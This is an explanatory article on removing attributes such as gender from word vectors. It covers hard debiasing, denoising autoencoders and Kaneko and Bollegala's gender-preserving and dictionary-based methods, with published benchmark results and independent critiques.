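# Removing an attribute from vector representations with denoising autoencoders while keeping the rest reconstructable

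## Vectors, unwanted attributes and autoencoders

Attribute removal changes the vectors inside a machine-learning system so that a chosen property, such as a person's gender or the laboratory a sample came from, no longer shows in them, while the rest of their content stays usable. Researchers also call it concept erasure, or debiasing when the property is social. One family of methods uses two neural networks in sequence. An encoder rewrites each vector without the property, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from the rewritten one. Losing information makes the reconstruction worse, so training discourages the encoder from removing more than necessary.

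### How gender gets into a word vector

A representation, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model uses to stand for a word, image, voice or text. The list usually has a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and similar things get similar lists.

In a hypothetical collection of news articles, *nurse* occurs 40 times near *hospital*, 30 times near *her* and 10 times near *his*, while *surgeon* occurs 45, 8 and 32 times near the same words. The resulting vectors, (40, 30, 10) and (45, 8, 32), have similar hospital counts but different pronoun counts. Counting neighbouring words has therefore recorded gender unintentionally, and a program that compares the two vectors will use the pronoun counts like any other numbers.

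Real word embeddings compress such patterns much more. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that the word2vec algorithm had produced from Google News text. It represents each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 unlabelled numbers. Arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies, since *man* minus *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, but it is also close to *computer programmer* minus *homemaker*. The occupations furthest towards *she* were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those furthest towards *he* were maestro, skipper and protege. American crowd workers rated the same occupations for gender stereotype, and their ratings correlated with the positions of the words (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same ordering). A second embedding, which a different algorithm had built from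 web pages, ordered the occupations similarly, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two.

Simply counting phrases would miss some of these gender associations. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, presumably because writers don't mention the gender that readers expect. Yet the vector for *nurse* is closer to the female words, because word2vec also captures indirect associations, through the other words that a word's neighbours appear with.

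Biased vectors do harm when another program relies on them. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for computer science students that returns two web pages, identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. If the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, John's page ranks higher. Recruitment software similarly turns a CV and a job advert into vectors and ranks candidates by closeness, so any bias in the vectors enters before the ranking rules apply, as Yadav (2026) points out in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*. Further training on job data does not by itself remove the bias. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) tested a model for matching jobs with skills and found that its gender associations were about as strong as its base model's on one benchmark and stronger on another.

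### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a remedy called hard debiasing, which treats gender as a direction in the vector space and removes each word's component along it. Researchers still compare later methods with hard debiasing.

To find the direction, they took ten word pairs such as *she* and *he* or *woman* and *man*, subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the ten differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. Below, g is the vector of length 1 in that direction.

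The next step, "neutralize", applies to words that ought to have no gender. For such a word w, the inner product w·g (multiply matching coordinates and add) measures how far the word leans towards one side. The method subtracts that much of g and stretches the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. The horizontal axis is gender, with female positive, so g = (1, 0), and the vertical axis stands for everything else. All vectors below are invented and have length 1. With *she* at (0.8, 0.6) and *he* at (−0.8, 0.6), the similarities, again inner products, change as follows.

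| Word | Vector before | Similarity to *she* / *he* | Vector after | Similarity to *she* / *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 / 0.00 | (0, 1) | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| programmer | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 / 0.80 | (0, 1) | 0.60 / 0.60 |

Each occupation is now equally close to both pronouns. The two occupations have also become the same vector. This is an artifact of the toy example, which has only two dimensions, so removing one leaves little to tell words apart. A 300-dimensional embedding would still have 299.

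Neutralizing alone does not always balance a pair. In the Google News embedding, *male* and *female* both lie on the female side of zero, *female* further out. Put them at (0.28, 0.96) and (0.8, 0.6), and a neutralized word at (0, 1) still has similarity 0.96 to *male* and only 0.60 to *female*. A further step, "equalize", gives both words their average non-gender part, here 0.78, and sets them at equal distances on either side of zero. They land at about (−0.63, 0.78) and (0.63, 0.78), and the neutral word has similarity 0.78 to each. There is a price. *Grandfather* has a legal sense, as in grandfathering a regulation, that *grandmother* lacks, and equalizing the pair wipes out the difference. (Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer version with an adjustable trade-off for cases where that matters.)

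Someone has to decide which words are neutral, since *mother* and *queen* should keep their gender. Bias can also survive between two neutral words. *Receptionist* lies much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of its similarity to *softball* to the gender direction. However, their formula only measures bias along that direction, and a good deal may lie elsewhere. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender in the language model BERT, describes a 2020 objection that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. If so, subtracting one direction leaves most of that information in place.

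### Autoencoders and what they keep

A neural network can learn to change vectors more flexibly than subtraction along a line does, but it needs a constraint to keep it from changing them too much. In the methods covered here, the autoencoder provides that constraint.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The encoder e turns the input vector x into a code z = e(x), and the decoder d turns the code into an estimate x̂ = d(z). The reconstruction error measures how far x̂ is from x, usually as the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over the training examples. If x is (0.6, 0.8) and the decoder returns (0.5, 0.8), the squared error for that example is 0.01. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the average error.

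A low reconstruction error is evidence that the code has kept information about the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) show in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* that minimizing this error maximizes a lower bound on the mutual information between input and code, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They add that keeping information is not enough to make a code useful. If the code has as many numbers as the input, the network can reach zero error by copying the input. The traditional safeguard is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input.

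An autoencoder with a bottleneck of k numbers and no nonlinear functions minimizes squared error by projecting the data onto the space spanned by the k leading principal components, as PCA does. Baldi and Hornik proved this in 1989, and Kaneko and Bollegala (2020) restate it for word vectors in *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings*. The remaining error equals the variation along the directions that the code drops. For example, if the variation along four directions is 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and the code keeps two numbers, the lowest reachable error is 1.5. The autoencoder finds the same space as PCA but generally describes it with different axes, so its code numbers remain correlated and come in no particular order (Plaut, 2018, *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*).

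The PCA result is a reason for caution in attribute removal, because squared error ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, regardless of what they mean. If gender accounts for much of the variation, an autoencoder trained only to minimize this error will preserve it. A subtle distinction that a later task depends on may be lost with little effect on the error. Nonlinear autoencoders are less restricted, though they are still trained on the same kind of error. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that linear autoencoders miss and nonlinear ones can learn.

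### Denoising, and how attribute removal turns it round

*Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) presents another way to prevent copying. Each time a training example comes up, the procedure sets a fixed share of its coordinates, chosen at random, to zero. The encoder receives the damaged vector, and the error compares the decoder's output with the undamaged one. For example, the network might receive (0.6, 0, 0.1, 0) and have to recover (0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.3). Copying the input no longer works, and the network can fill in the missing values only by using how coordinates depend on one another in real data.

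Real images or word vectors occupy a thin, curved region of the space available to them, and random corruption usually moves a point out of that region. A denoising autoencoder learns to move the point back, in larger steps the farther out it lies, and so learns where real data lie. Inputs are corrupted only during training; afterwards the encoder works on clean inputs.

Vincent and colleagues wanted codes that would help classifiers, and they tested them on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They stacked three encoders from denoising autoencoders, added a classifier and trained the whole network. The error rate was 16.68% on digits with photographic backgrounds, compared with 23.00% for a stack of ordinary autoencoders. On plain digits, the rates were 2.80% and 3.46%. The best versions often had a first code of about 2,000 numbers, which is large enough that an ordinary autoencoder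 could have just copied the input into it.

*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2019) applies the denoising autoencoder to attribute removal, treating the attribute as the noise. In the 2008 method, the experimenter adds the noise and so has the clean vector to use as a target. But no one has a clean, genderless vector for *nurse*, since the input already carries the attribute. A separate term in the training loss therefore trains the encoder to remove the attribute, while the decoder learns to rebuild the original, biased vector from the debiased code.

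Removing an attribute therefore conflicts with reconstructing the original vector. In the two-dimensional example, *nurse* and *programmer* both ended up as (0, 1). A decoder that receives only (0, 1) does best by returning the average of the two originals, (0.16, 0.88), which gives a squared error of 0.20 for each word. Further training of the decoder can't lower this error, but the encoder can lower it by letting some gender information back into the code. One solution is a conditional decoder, which receives the attribute's value as well as the code. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) builds its method on one. Given that the word leaned female, such a decoder can return (0.6, 0.8) exactly from a code that contains no gender information.

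### Measuring what is left

Comparing distances between vectors is an unreliable way to check for an attribute. Yadav scored embedding models by the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, and one type of further training appeared to make bias much worse. After she centred the vectors on their mean or removed their leading principal components, this effect became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

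The usual test is to train a classifier, called an attacker or probe, to predict the attribute C from the treated vectors. Leakage is how much better than chance the strongest attacker tried predicts C. Chance depends on the data. If 70% of the biographies describe men, always answering "man" is right 70% of the time, so an attacker with 72% accuracy has found very little. Even when measured leakage is low, an attacker that wasn't tried might predict C better.

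A firmer standard for linear attackers is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at the attribute from the treated vectors. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector, a condition that closed-form erasure methods can meet. However, a nonlinear predictor can still recover the attribute from some linearly guarded vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives the example of four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Suppose the clusters are equally large, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the data are linearly guarded, but the sign of the product of the two coordinates always gives the gender.

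A straight line that separates the corner at (1, 1) as "woman" from the rest as "man" still classifies three of these four clusters correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers the predictor's expected loss (a penalty that grows with confident mistakes) but not its accuracy after a yes-or-no cut. The distinction matters somewhat in practice because most published leakage figures are accuracies.

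Utility is how well the treated vectors still serve their intended task, such as predicting a person's profession from a biography. Low leakage means little without utility, because an encoder that maps every input to nearly the same vector reduces leakage to chance but also destroys utility. This failure is known as collapse. Even without collapse, some loss of utility may be unavoidable because, as long as most nurses are women, a vector that identifies a nurse also reveals something about gender.

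## The original recipe: debiasing word vectors with an encoder and a decoder

Hard debiasing either neutralizes a word or leaves it unchanged, so it requires sorting the words first. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to do this, but if it misclassifies a stereotyped profession as a gendered word, that word keeps all of its bias. Kaneko and Bollegala instead trained one network to treat words differently according to how they relate to gender. *Beard* should stay close to male words and *bikini* to female ones, because a recommendation system, for example, could use those associations. *Programmer* and *homemaker* should lose their gender associations. The method, called gender-preserving debiasing, learns these distinctions from four lists of example words.

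### The word lists and the networks

The feminine and masculine lists each have 223 words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*. Both lists come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). For the neutral list, two annotators picked 1,031 words from the 3,000 most frequent in English. The stereotyped list has 166 professions that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected, each associated with one gender.

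The vectors to be debiased came from GloVe, an algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. Kaneko and Bollegala ran it on the English Wikipedia of January 2017 and got a vector of 300 numbers for each of 322,636 words. The four lists together have 1,643 words, about half a percent of that vocabulary, and the encoder has to generalize from them to all the other words.

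The method uses four networks. The encoder e produces the code z = e(x), which serves as the debiased vector. The decoder d and two small gender regressors take z as input. The feminine regressor c_f outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how feminine the word is, and the masculine regressor c_m does the same for masculinity.

### The four losses

Two losses keep gender in the words that should have it. The feminine regressor should return 1 for words on the feminine list and 0 for all others:

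L_f = Σ (c_f(z) − 1)² over feminine words + Σ c_f(z)² over all other words

L_m is the same for the masculine regressor and the masculine list. (The published formula has the feminine regressor in the second sum of L_m, evidently a misprint.)

A third loss removes gender from the neutral and stereotyped words. It needs a gender direction, which Kaneko and Bollegala calculate from pairs such as *he* and *she*, after encoding:

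v = average of e(male word) − e(female word) over the pairs

L_g = Σ (v·z)² over neutral and stereotyped words

L_g is zero when all these codes are at right angles to v. Hard debiasing imposes the same condition on word vectors by subtraction, but here training only moves the codes towards it. The gender direction among the codes shifts as the encoder changes, so the procedure recalculates v after every epoch (one pass through the training words). It keeps v fixed within an epoch because otherwise the encoder could reduce L_g by drawing male and female words together until v had shrunk to almost nothing.

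The published formula for L_g contains the original word vector where the code should be, although Kaneko and Bollegala describe the loss as acting on the debiased words. As printed, the formula would not train the encoder, because neither the original vector nor v changes during an epoch.

The last loss is the reconstruction error, and the total is a weighted sum:

L_r = Σ ‖d(z) − x‖² over all words

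L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

Kaneko and Bollegala set λ_r to 1.0 and the other three weights to 0.0001 each.

### A stereotyped word and a feminine word

Suppose that *nurse* and *waitress* pass through a half-trained network. The outputs below are invented, but the weights are the published ones.

| Loss | *nurse* (stereotyped) | *waitress* (feminine) |
|---|---|---|
| L_f | output 0.3, target 0: 0.09 | output 0.8, target 1: 0.04 |
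| L_m | output 0.1, target 0: 0.01 | output 0.1, target 0: 0.01 |
| L_g | v·z = −0.4: 0.16 | does not apply |
| L_r | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weighted total | 0.050026 | 0.050005 |

For *waitress*, the feminine regressor and the decoder don't conflict, because both need a code that shows the word's gender. For *nurse*, L_g pushes the code towards the neutral position, but the decoder still has to reconstruct the original vector, including its female lean.

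The weights strongly favour the decoder. Bringing v·z for *nurse* from −0.4 to 0 would lower the total by 0.000016, and a new error of just 0.004 in one of the 300 reconstructed numbers would cancel that gain. The small terms may still have an effect, because many different encoders can reconstruct the vectors almost perfectly, and even a tiny weight can affect which one is chosen.

The regressors do not force the encoder to remove gender. L_f penalizes nonzero outputs on *nurse*, and the encoder could reduce this loss by making the code less feminine. But training also adjusts the regressor to reduce the same loss, so the regressor can instead learn to tell nurses from waitresses. No part of the network is trained to find gender in the code of *nurse*, as an attacker would be. L_g covers only one direction, so the encoder can keep L_g low and still let the decoder reconstruct the vector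 by storing the female lean in another direction.

### Training

The code has 300 numbers, as many as the input, so there is no bottleneck. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers, and the regressors each have one.

Kaneko and Bollegala call the network a denoising autoencoder, but its only noise is dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training. The dropout probability is 0.01, so an average of three numbers are zeroed in a layer of 300. With a code this wide and so little noise, little prevents the network from nearly copying its input.

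The parts are first trained separately. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct 5,000 randomly chosen word vectors, with dropout at 0.05, and the regressors learn from the gendered lists. Starting from pre-trained regressors gave faster and better results than starting from random ones. Because the neutral list is much longer than the others, the procedure discards some of its examples.

Kaneko and Bollegala used a development set of 80 words, 20 from each list, to choose the weights. They report that raising the three small weights relative to λ_r made reconstruction worse, and conclude that accurate reconstruction is an important requirement. They do not report whether higher weights would have removed more gender information.

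### The SemBias test

The main test of debiasing was SemBias, a set of 440 analogy questions by Zhao and colleagues. Each question offers four word pairs. One pair differs in gender by definition (*waiter*, *waitress*), one reflects a gender stereotype (*doctor*, *nurse*), and two are unrelated to gender (*dog*, *cat* and *cup*, *lid*). The test subtracts one vector from the other in each pair and selects the pair whose difference is closest in direction to *he* minus *she*. With good vectors, this should nearly always be the definitional pair and almost never the stereotyped one.

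The 440 questions combine each of 22 definitional pairs with each of 20 stereotyped pairs. Twenty of the definitional pairs also occur in the training lists. The questions built from the other two pairs form a subset of 40, which tests whether a method works on gendered words it was not trained on.

Zhao and colleagues wrote SemBias to test their own method, GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe). GN-GloVe trains new word vectors from text and reserves the last number of each vector for gender. One added loss pushes male and female words apart in that number, and another keeps the remaining numbers of neutral words at right angles to a gender direction. Users who want vectors without gender can drop the last number. GN-GloVe needs the original text and a full training run, whereas Kaneko and Bollegala's encoder works on any finished set of vectors, including those from GN-GloVe.

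The table gives the percentage of questions on which each type of pair came first, as Kaneko and Bollegala report. Each cell lists the figure for all 440 questions, then the figure for the 40-question subset. The "plain autoencoder" is the same network trained only on the reconstruction error.

| Vectors | Definitional (all / subset) | Stereotyped (all / subset) | Unrelated (all / subset) |
|---|---|---|---|
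| GloVe | 80.2 / 57.5 | 10.9 / 20 | 8.9 / 22.5 |
| Hard debiasing | 84.1 / 25 | 9.5 / 47.5 | 6.4 / 27.5 |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7 / 75 | 1.4 / 15 | 0.9 / 10 |
| Plain autoencoder on GloVe | 82.7 / 62.5 | 8.2 / 17.5 | 9.1 / 20 |
| Full method on GloVe | 84.3 / 65 | 8.0 / 15 | 7.7 / 20 |
| Plain autoencoder on GN-GloVe | 98.0 / 77.5 | 1.6 / 17.5 | 0.5 / 5 |
| Full method on GN-GloVe | 98.4 / 82.5 | 1.1 / 12.5 | 0.5 / 5 |

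The full method applied to GN-GloVe has the best scores, but GN-GloVe alone was already close to them. This is partly because GN-GloVe's training pushes apart the words that make up most of the definitional pairs.

On ordinary GloVe vectors, comparing the full method with the plain autoencoder isolates the effect of the gender losses, because the two differ in nothing else. The full method picks the definitional pair in 84.3% of questions and the plain autoencoder in 82.7%, a difference of seven questions out of 440. They pick the stereotyped pair in 8.0% and 8.2% of questions, a difference of one question. One question in the subset is worth 2.5 points, so the differences there are also one question each. The plain autoencoder has no debiasing loss, yet it reduces stereotyped answers from GloVe's 10.9% to 8.2%, which is most of the full method's improvement. Kaneko and Bollegala mark the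 full method's 84.3% as significantly better than GloVe's 80.2%, but they report no significance test between the full method and the autoencoder. The questions also reuse the same 42 pairs, so they provide less evidence than 440 independent questions would.

The figures for hard debiasing are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had published the same numbers with the stereotyped and unrelated columns swapped, giving 6.4% stereotyped and 9.5% unrelated on the full set, and 27.5% stereotyped and 47.5% unrelated on the subset. If their version is right, hard debiasing gives fewer stereotyped answers on the full set than gender-preserving debiasing does.

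### Analogies and word similarity

Kaneko and Bollegala used two standard kinds of test to check that the vectors had kept the rest of each word's meaning. Analogy tests use the vectors to answer questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?". Similarity tests measure the rank correlation between people's ratings of how alike pairs of words are and the similarities of their vectors.

Biased word vectors can score better on similarity datasets because the ratings can be biased too. In one dataset, *sexy* has higher similarity ratings with *lady* and *girl* than with *man* and *guy*. Kaneko and Bollegala therefore balanced the datasets by adding opposite-gender counterparts of gendered pairs with the same ratings. For example, they added (*baby*, *father*) with the rating of (*baby*, *mother*). The first three columns below show the percentage of analogies solved on three datasets, and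 the others show correlations (times 100) on six balanced similarity datasets.

| Vectors | Google | MSR | SemEval | WS | RG | MTurk | RW | MEN | SimLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 70.3 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 62.9 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 37.5 | 72.6 | 35.9 |
| Hard debiasing | 70.7 | 54.4 | 39.1 | 63.1 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 37.4 | 72.5 | 36.1 |
| GN-GloVe | 68.6 | 51.5 | 39.1 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 65.5 | 40.1 | 74.5 | 38.1 |
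| Plain autoencoder on GloVe | 70.5 | 52.6 | 38.9 | 62.6 | 76.8 | 64.1 | 35.8 | 71.5 | 35.9 |
| Full method on GloVe | 69.9 | 51.3 | 38.5 | 61.0 | 75.5 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 35.0 |
| Full method on GN-GloVe | 69.0 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 67.4 | 43.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 |

The losses are small, as Kaneko and Bollegala say. But they also write that their method, on both GloVe and GN-GloVe, performs best on all the balanced similarity datasets, and their results contradict this. The full method on GN-GloVe is best on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, RG, which has only 77 pairs after balancing, it has the lowest score of all, 72.2, and the plain autoencoder has the highest, 76.8. The full method on GloVe is best on none of the six.

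On GloVe vectors, the full method also scores below the plain autoencoder in every column, by 0.9 to 1.6 points on the similarity datasets. The gender losses therefore lower scores slightly but consistently. On GN-GloVe, the full method instead beats the plain autoencoder on every balanced dataset except RG, and Kaneko and Bollegala do not explain the reversal.

### Independent tests of the debiased vectors

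SemBias measures gender along one direction, the difference between *he* and *she*. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, instead tested how words relate to one another. After debiasing, *nurse* may be no closer to *she* than to *he* but still have *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* as neighbours, so the gender associated with it remains easy to guess. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe and found that much of the bias remained in both.

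Yang and Feng (2019), in *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations*, ran the same tests on the vectors that Kaneko and Bollegala released. Each test begins by ranking words by how far they lean towards *he* or *she* in the original GloVe vectors.

- **Clustering** takes the 500 most male and 500 most female words, divides their debiased vectors into two groups by closeness, and checks how well the groups match the original genders. A random division would score about 50%.
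- **Neighbours** correlates each word's original lean with the share of male-leaning words among its 100 nearest neighbours after debiasing. A second version covers only professions.
- **Classifier** trains an attacker on 1,000 strongly leaning words and has it guess the gender of 4,000 others.

| Vectors | Clustering | Neighbours | Neighbours, professions | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100% | 0.7727 | 0.8200 | 99.80% |
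| Gender-preserving | 100% | 0.7700 | 0.8102 | 99.78% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.5% | 0.6884 | 0.7161 | 90.68% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 0.7336 | 0.7925 | 98.15% |

By these measures, gender-preserving debiasing removed almost no gender information. The attacker's accuracy fell by 0.02 points, or about one word in 4,000. Hard debiasing also left much of the gender information in the vectors, but it had a visible effect on every test.

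Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) found the same in *Double-Hard Debias*. They clustered the 100, 500 and 1,000 most biased words of each gender, and the released gender-preserving vectors scored 100% each time. Hard debiasing scored between 59.0% and 68.1%, considerably better than in Yang and Feng's test, so its score depends on the details of the set-up. Both groups were presenting rival methods, but they used Kaneko and Bollegala's own vectors, so poor tuning by a competitor can't explain the result.

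The vectors barely changed even along the direction the method targets. Yang and Feng report an average lean towards *he* or *she* of 0.0375 for GloVe, 0.0366 for the gender-preserving vectors and 0.0007 for hard debiasing. They describe these figures as averages over the 1,000 most biased words, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*, give the same figures as averages over the 50,000 most frequent words. Either way, most of the words were not on the training lists, so the encoder may have neutralized its training examples without generalizing to the rest of the vocabulary.

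Generalization can't be the whole explanation, though, because *nurse* is a standard example of a stereotyped profession and did no better. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) lists the nearest neighbours of *nurse* in several sets of vectors. *Woman* ranks 25th in GloVe, 144th after hard debiasing and 237th in GN-GloVe. In the gender-preserving vectors it ranks 16th, closer than in the original GloVe.

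### What the gender losses added

The released vectors show how the whole method performs, but not which part of it is responsible. Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, used Kaneko and Bollegala's code for both the full method and the plain autoencoder. Both picked the definitional pair in 84.09% of SemBias questions, and the full method picked the stereotyped pair in one more question than the autoencoder did (8.18% against 7.95%). Their scores on the 40-question subset were identical. The full method did not repeat the seven-question advantage it had in the original results.

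The plain autoencoder and the full method also had similar results on the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures, for example, whether mathematics words are closer than arts words to male rather than female words. An effect size of 0 means no association. The effect size for mathematics and arts was 0.494 in GloVe, 0.967 after the plain autoencoder and 0.966 after the full method. Both strengthened the stereotype, and the autoencoder alone accounts for the whole change. Wang and colleagues saw a similar increase in the released vectors, from 0.55 to 0.87.

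Shin and colleagues also translated SemBias into Spanish and Korean and applied the methods to vectors for those languages. In Spanish, the full method reduced stereotyped answers slightly, from 17.4% to 15.9%, and the plain autoencoder reduced them to 15.6%. In Korean, the full method raised stereotyped answers from 7.5% to 15.6% and lowered definitional answers from 80.4% to 55.9%. The plain autoencoder lowered definitional answers nearly as much, to 57.7%, but raised stereotyped answers less, to 11.9%.

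The combination with GN-GloVe, which had the best SemBias scores in the 2019 results, did badly with human judges. Shin and colleagues had 18 people rate how seven sets of vectors completed analogies such as "man is to woman as boss is to what?". On a scale where higher means less biased, the original GloVe vectors scored 0.447 and the combination 0.328. For whether the analogies made sense, they scored 0.875 and 0.421. The combination came last on both questions. SemBias only involves choosing among four given pairs, which is much easier than finding a sensible word in the whole vocabulary.

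### Effects on other programs

The best evidence for the method comes from coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In one sentence from the WinoBias test, a physician hires a secretary because "he" (or "she") has too many clients. A biased program does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues trained a coreference program on different sets of vectors and measured the gap between its scores on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The gap was 30.2 points with GloVe and 15.7 with hard debiasing. Yang and Feng used the same set-up with the gender-preserving vectors and got a gap of 18.8. Wang and colleagues found that the gap fell from 29.0 to 20.0 on the same type of sentence and from 15.2 to 8.6 on a second type.

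This is a real improvement, and it is hard to reconcile with the vectors clustering by gender as perfectly as before. WinoBias is about professions, which the method trains on directly, so the encoder may have changed the vectors for those words enough to help this program while leaving most other words unaffected. The plain autoencoder might also have narrowed the gap as much, but neither Yang and Feng nor Wang and colleagues included it in the coreference test.

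Performance also fell on other tasks. Yang and Feng represented sentences by the average of their word vectors and compared the similarities between sentences with human ratings. Across five sets of sentences, the correlation fell by 3.1 to 4.3 points with the gender-preserving vectors and by at most 1.2 points with hard debiasing. When Shin and colleagues labelled words with their parts of speech, the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) dropped by 2.9% with both the full method and the plain autoencoder, and by 0.7% with hard debiasing.

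Much of the drop in tagging performance probably comes from a change of coordinates. The decoder can rebuild the original vector from the code, but the training losses don't require the code to resemble that vector. A program trained on the original vectors may therefore perform poorly on the codes even if they keep all the information. When Ding and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on GloVe and then swapped in the gender-preserving vectors, its F1 score fell by 0.102, compared with 0.078 for hard debiasing. When they retrained the tagger on the new vectors, the score fell by only 0.007, compared with 0.019 for hard debiasing. A program therefore needs retraining before it uses these vectors, although Kaneko and Bollegala describe them as drop-in replacements.

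## Defining the attribute by dictionary definitions or by gender-swapped vectors

Gender-preserving debiasing uses four hand-made word lists to learn what to remove. Two later designs specify the target differently. The first compares a word's vector with the word's dictionary definition and targets whatever the definition leaves out. The second makes an opposite-gender copy of the vector and averages it with the original.

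### Dictionary definitions as a reference

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, assume that definitions are free of the social associations that word vectors pick up from ordinary text. For example, defining *nurse* requires mentioning care for the sick but does not require mentioning women. The user never names an attribute, so a single training run can act on gender, race and age.

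The method first turns each definition into a vector s. It averages the vectors of the words in the definition, giving rare words more weight, and removes the first principal component of all such averages. The encoder then produces the code z = e(x), which serves as the debiased vector, and two decoders, d₁ and d₂, take the code as input. There are three losses:

J_c = ‖d₁(z) − x‖²

J_d = ‖d₂(z) − s‖²

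J_a = (e(φ)·z)², where φ = x − (x·s / s·s) s

J_c is the usual reconstruction error, and J_d requires the code to contain enough information to rebuild the definition vector. For J_a, the method subtracts from x its component along s. The remainder φ stands for the bias, and J_a is zero when the code is at right angles to the encoded φ. (The 2021 formula divides by the length of s where it should divide by the squared length. An, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Learning Bias-reduced Word Embeddings Using Dictionary Definitions*, give the correct version.)

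Suppose a vector has three coordinates, for gender, medicine and night work, and *nurse* is at (0.6, 0.7, 0.4). If the definition vector is (0, 1, 0), then φ is (0.6, 0, 0.4). J_a acts against both the female lean and the link with night work, because the definition mentions neither. Only the reconstruction error preserves useful knowledge that a definition omits. If the definition mentioned women and its vector were (0.6, 0.7, 0), φ would be (0, 0, 0.4), and J_a would not act against the female lean.

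The weights of the three losses add up to 1, and the reconstruction loss, J_c, has a weight of 0.99998. Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights that gave the lowest total loss on 1,000 held-out words. This criterion favours whichever loss is smallest, which here was the reconstruction loss. They point out that the losses differ in scale and give factors of 0.005 for J_c, 0.269 for J_d and 21.2 for J_a. With those factors, reconstruction still accounts for about 96% of the total, J_a for 4% and J_d for about 0.05%.

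### How much bias the dictionary method removes

The definitions came from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They covered between 54,528 and 64,779 words, depending on the vectors, far more than the original recipe's lists. Kaneko and Bollegala tested three sets of vectors, including some from fastText, an algorithm that also uses parts of words. The table gives scores before and after debiasing, and its first three rows are effect sizes from the Word Embedding Association Test.

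| Test | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths/arts and gender | 0.85 → 0.53 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Science/arts and gender | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
| European/African American names and pleasantness | 0.46 → 0.16 | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| SemBias, stereotyped answers (%) | 13.4 → 12.3 | 12.0 → 11.4 | 5.5 → 4.3 |
| WinoBias gap, first sentence type | 20.2 → 18.9 | 19.9 → 17.4 | 18.1 → 18.1 |
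| Word similarity (SimLex) | 44.7 → 46.5 | 39.5 → 45.1 | 44.2 → 47.3 |
| Analogies (Google) | 74.0 → 73.7 | 76.8 → 77.3 | 87.1 → 85.7 |

The changes on SemBias amount to three to five questions out of 440. The maths and science associations became stronger on GloVe and weaker on word2vec and fastText. The harmless association of flowers rather than insects with pleasantness also weakened on word2vec (1.46 to 1.35) and fastText (1.29 to 1.09), so part of the effect there may be a general weakening of associations.

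Similarity scores rose on almost every dataset, which Kaneko and Bollegala attribute to the information in the definitions. But they did not compare against a plain autoencoder, and they had found in 2020 that autoencoding alone improves word vectors. J_d also contributes very little to the total loss.

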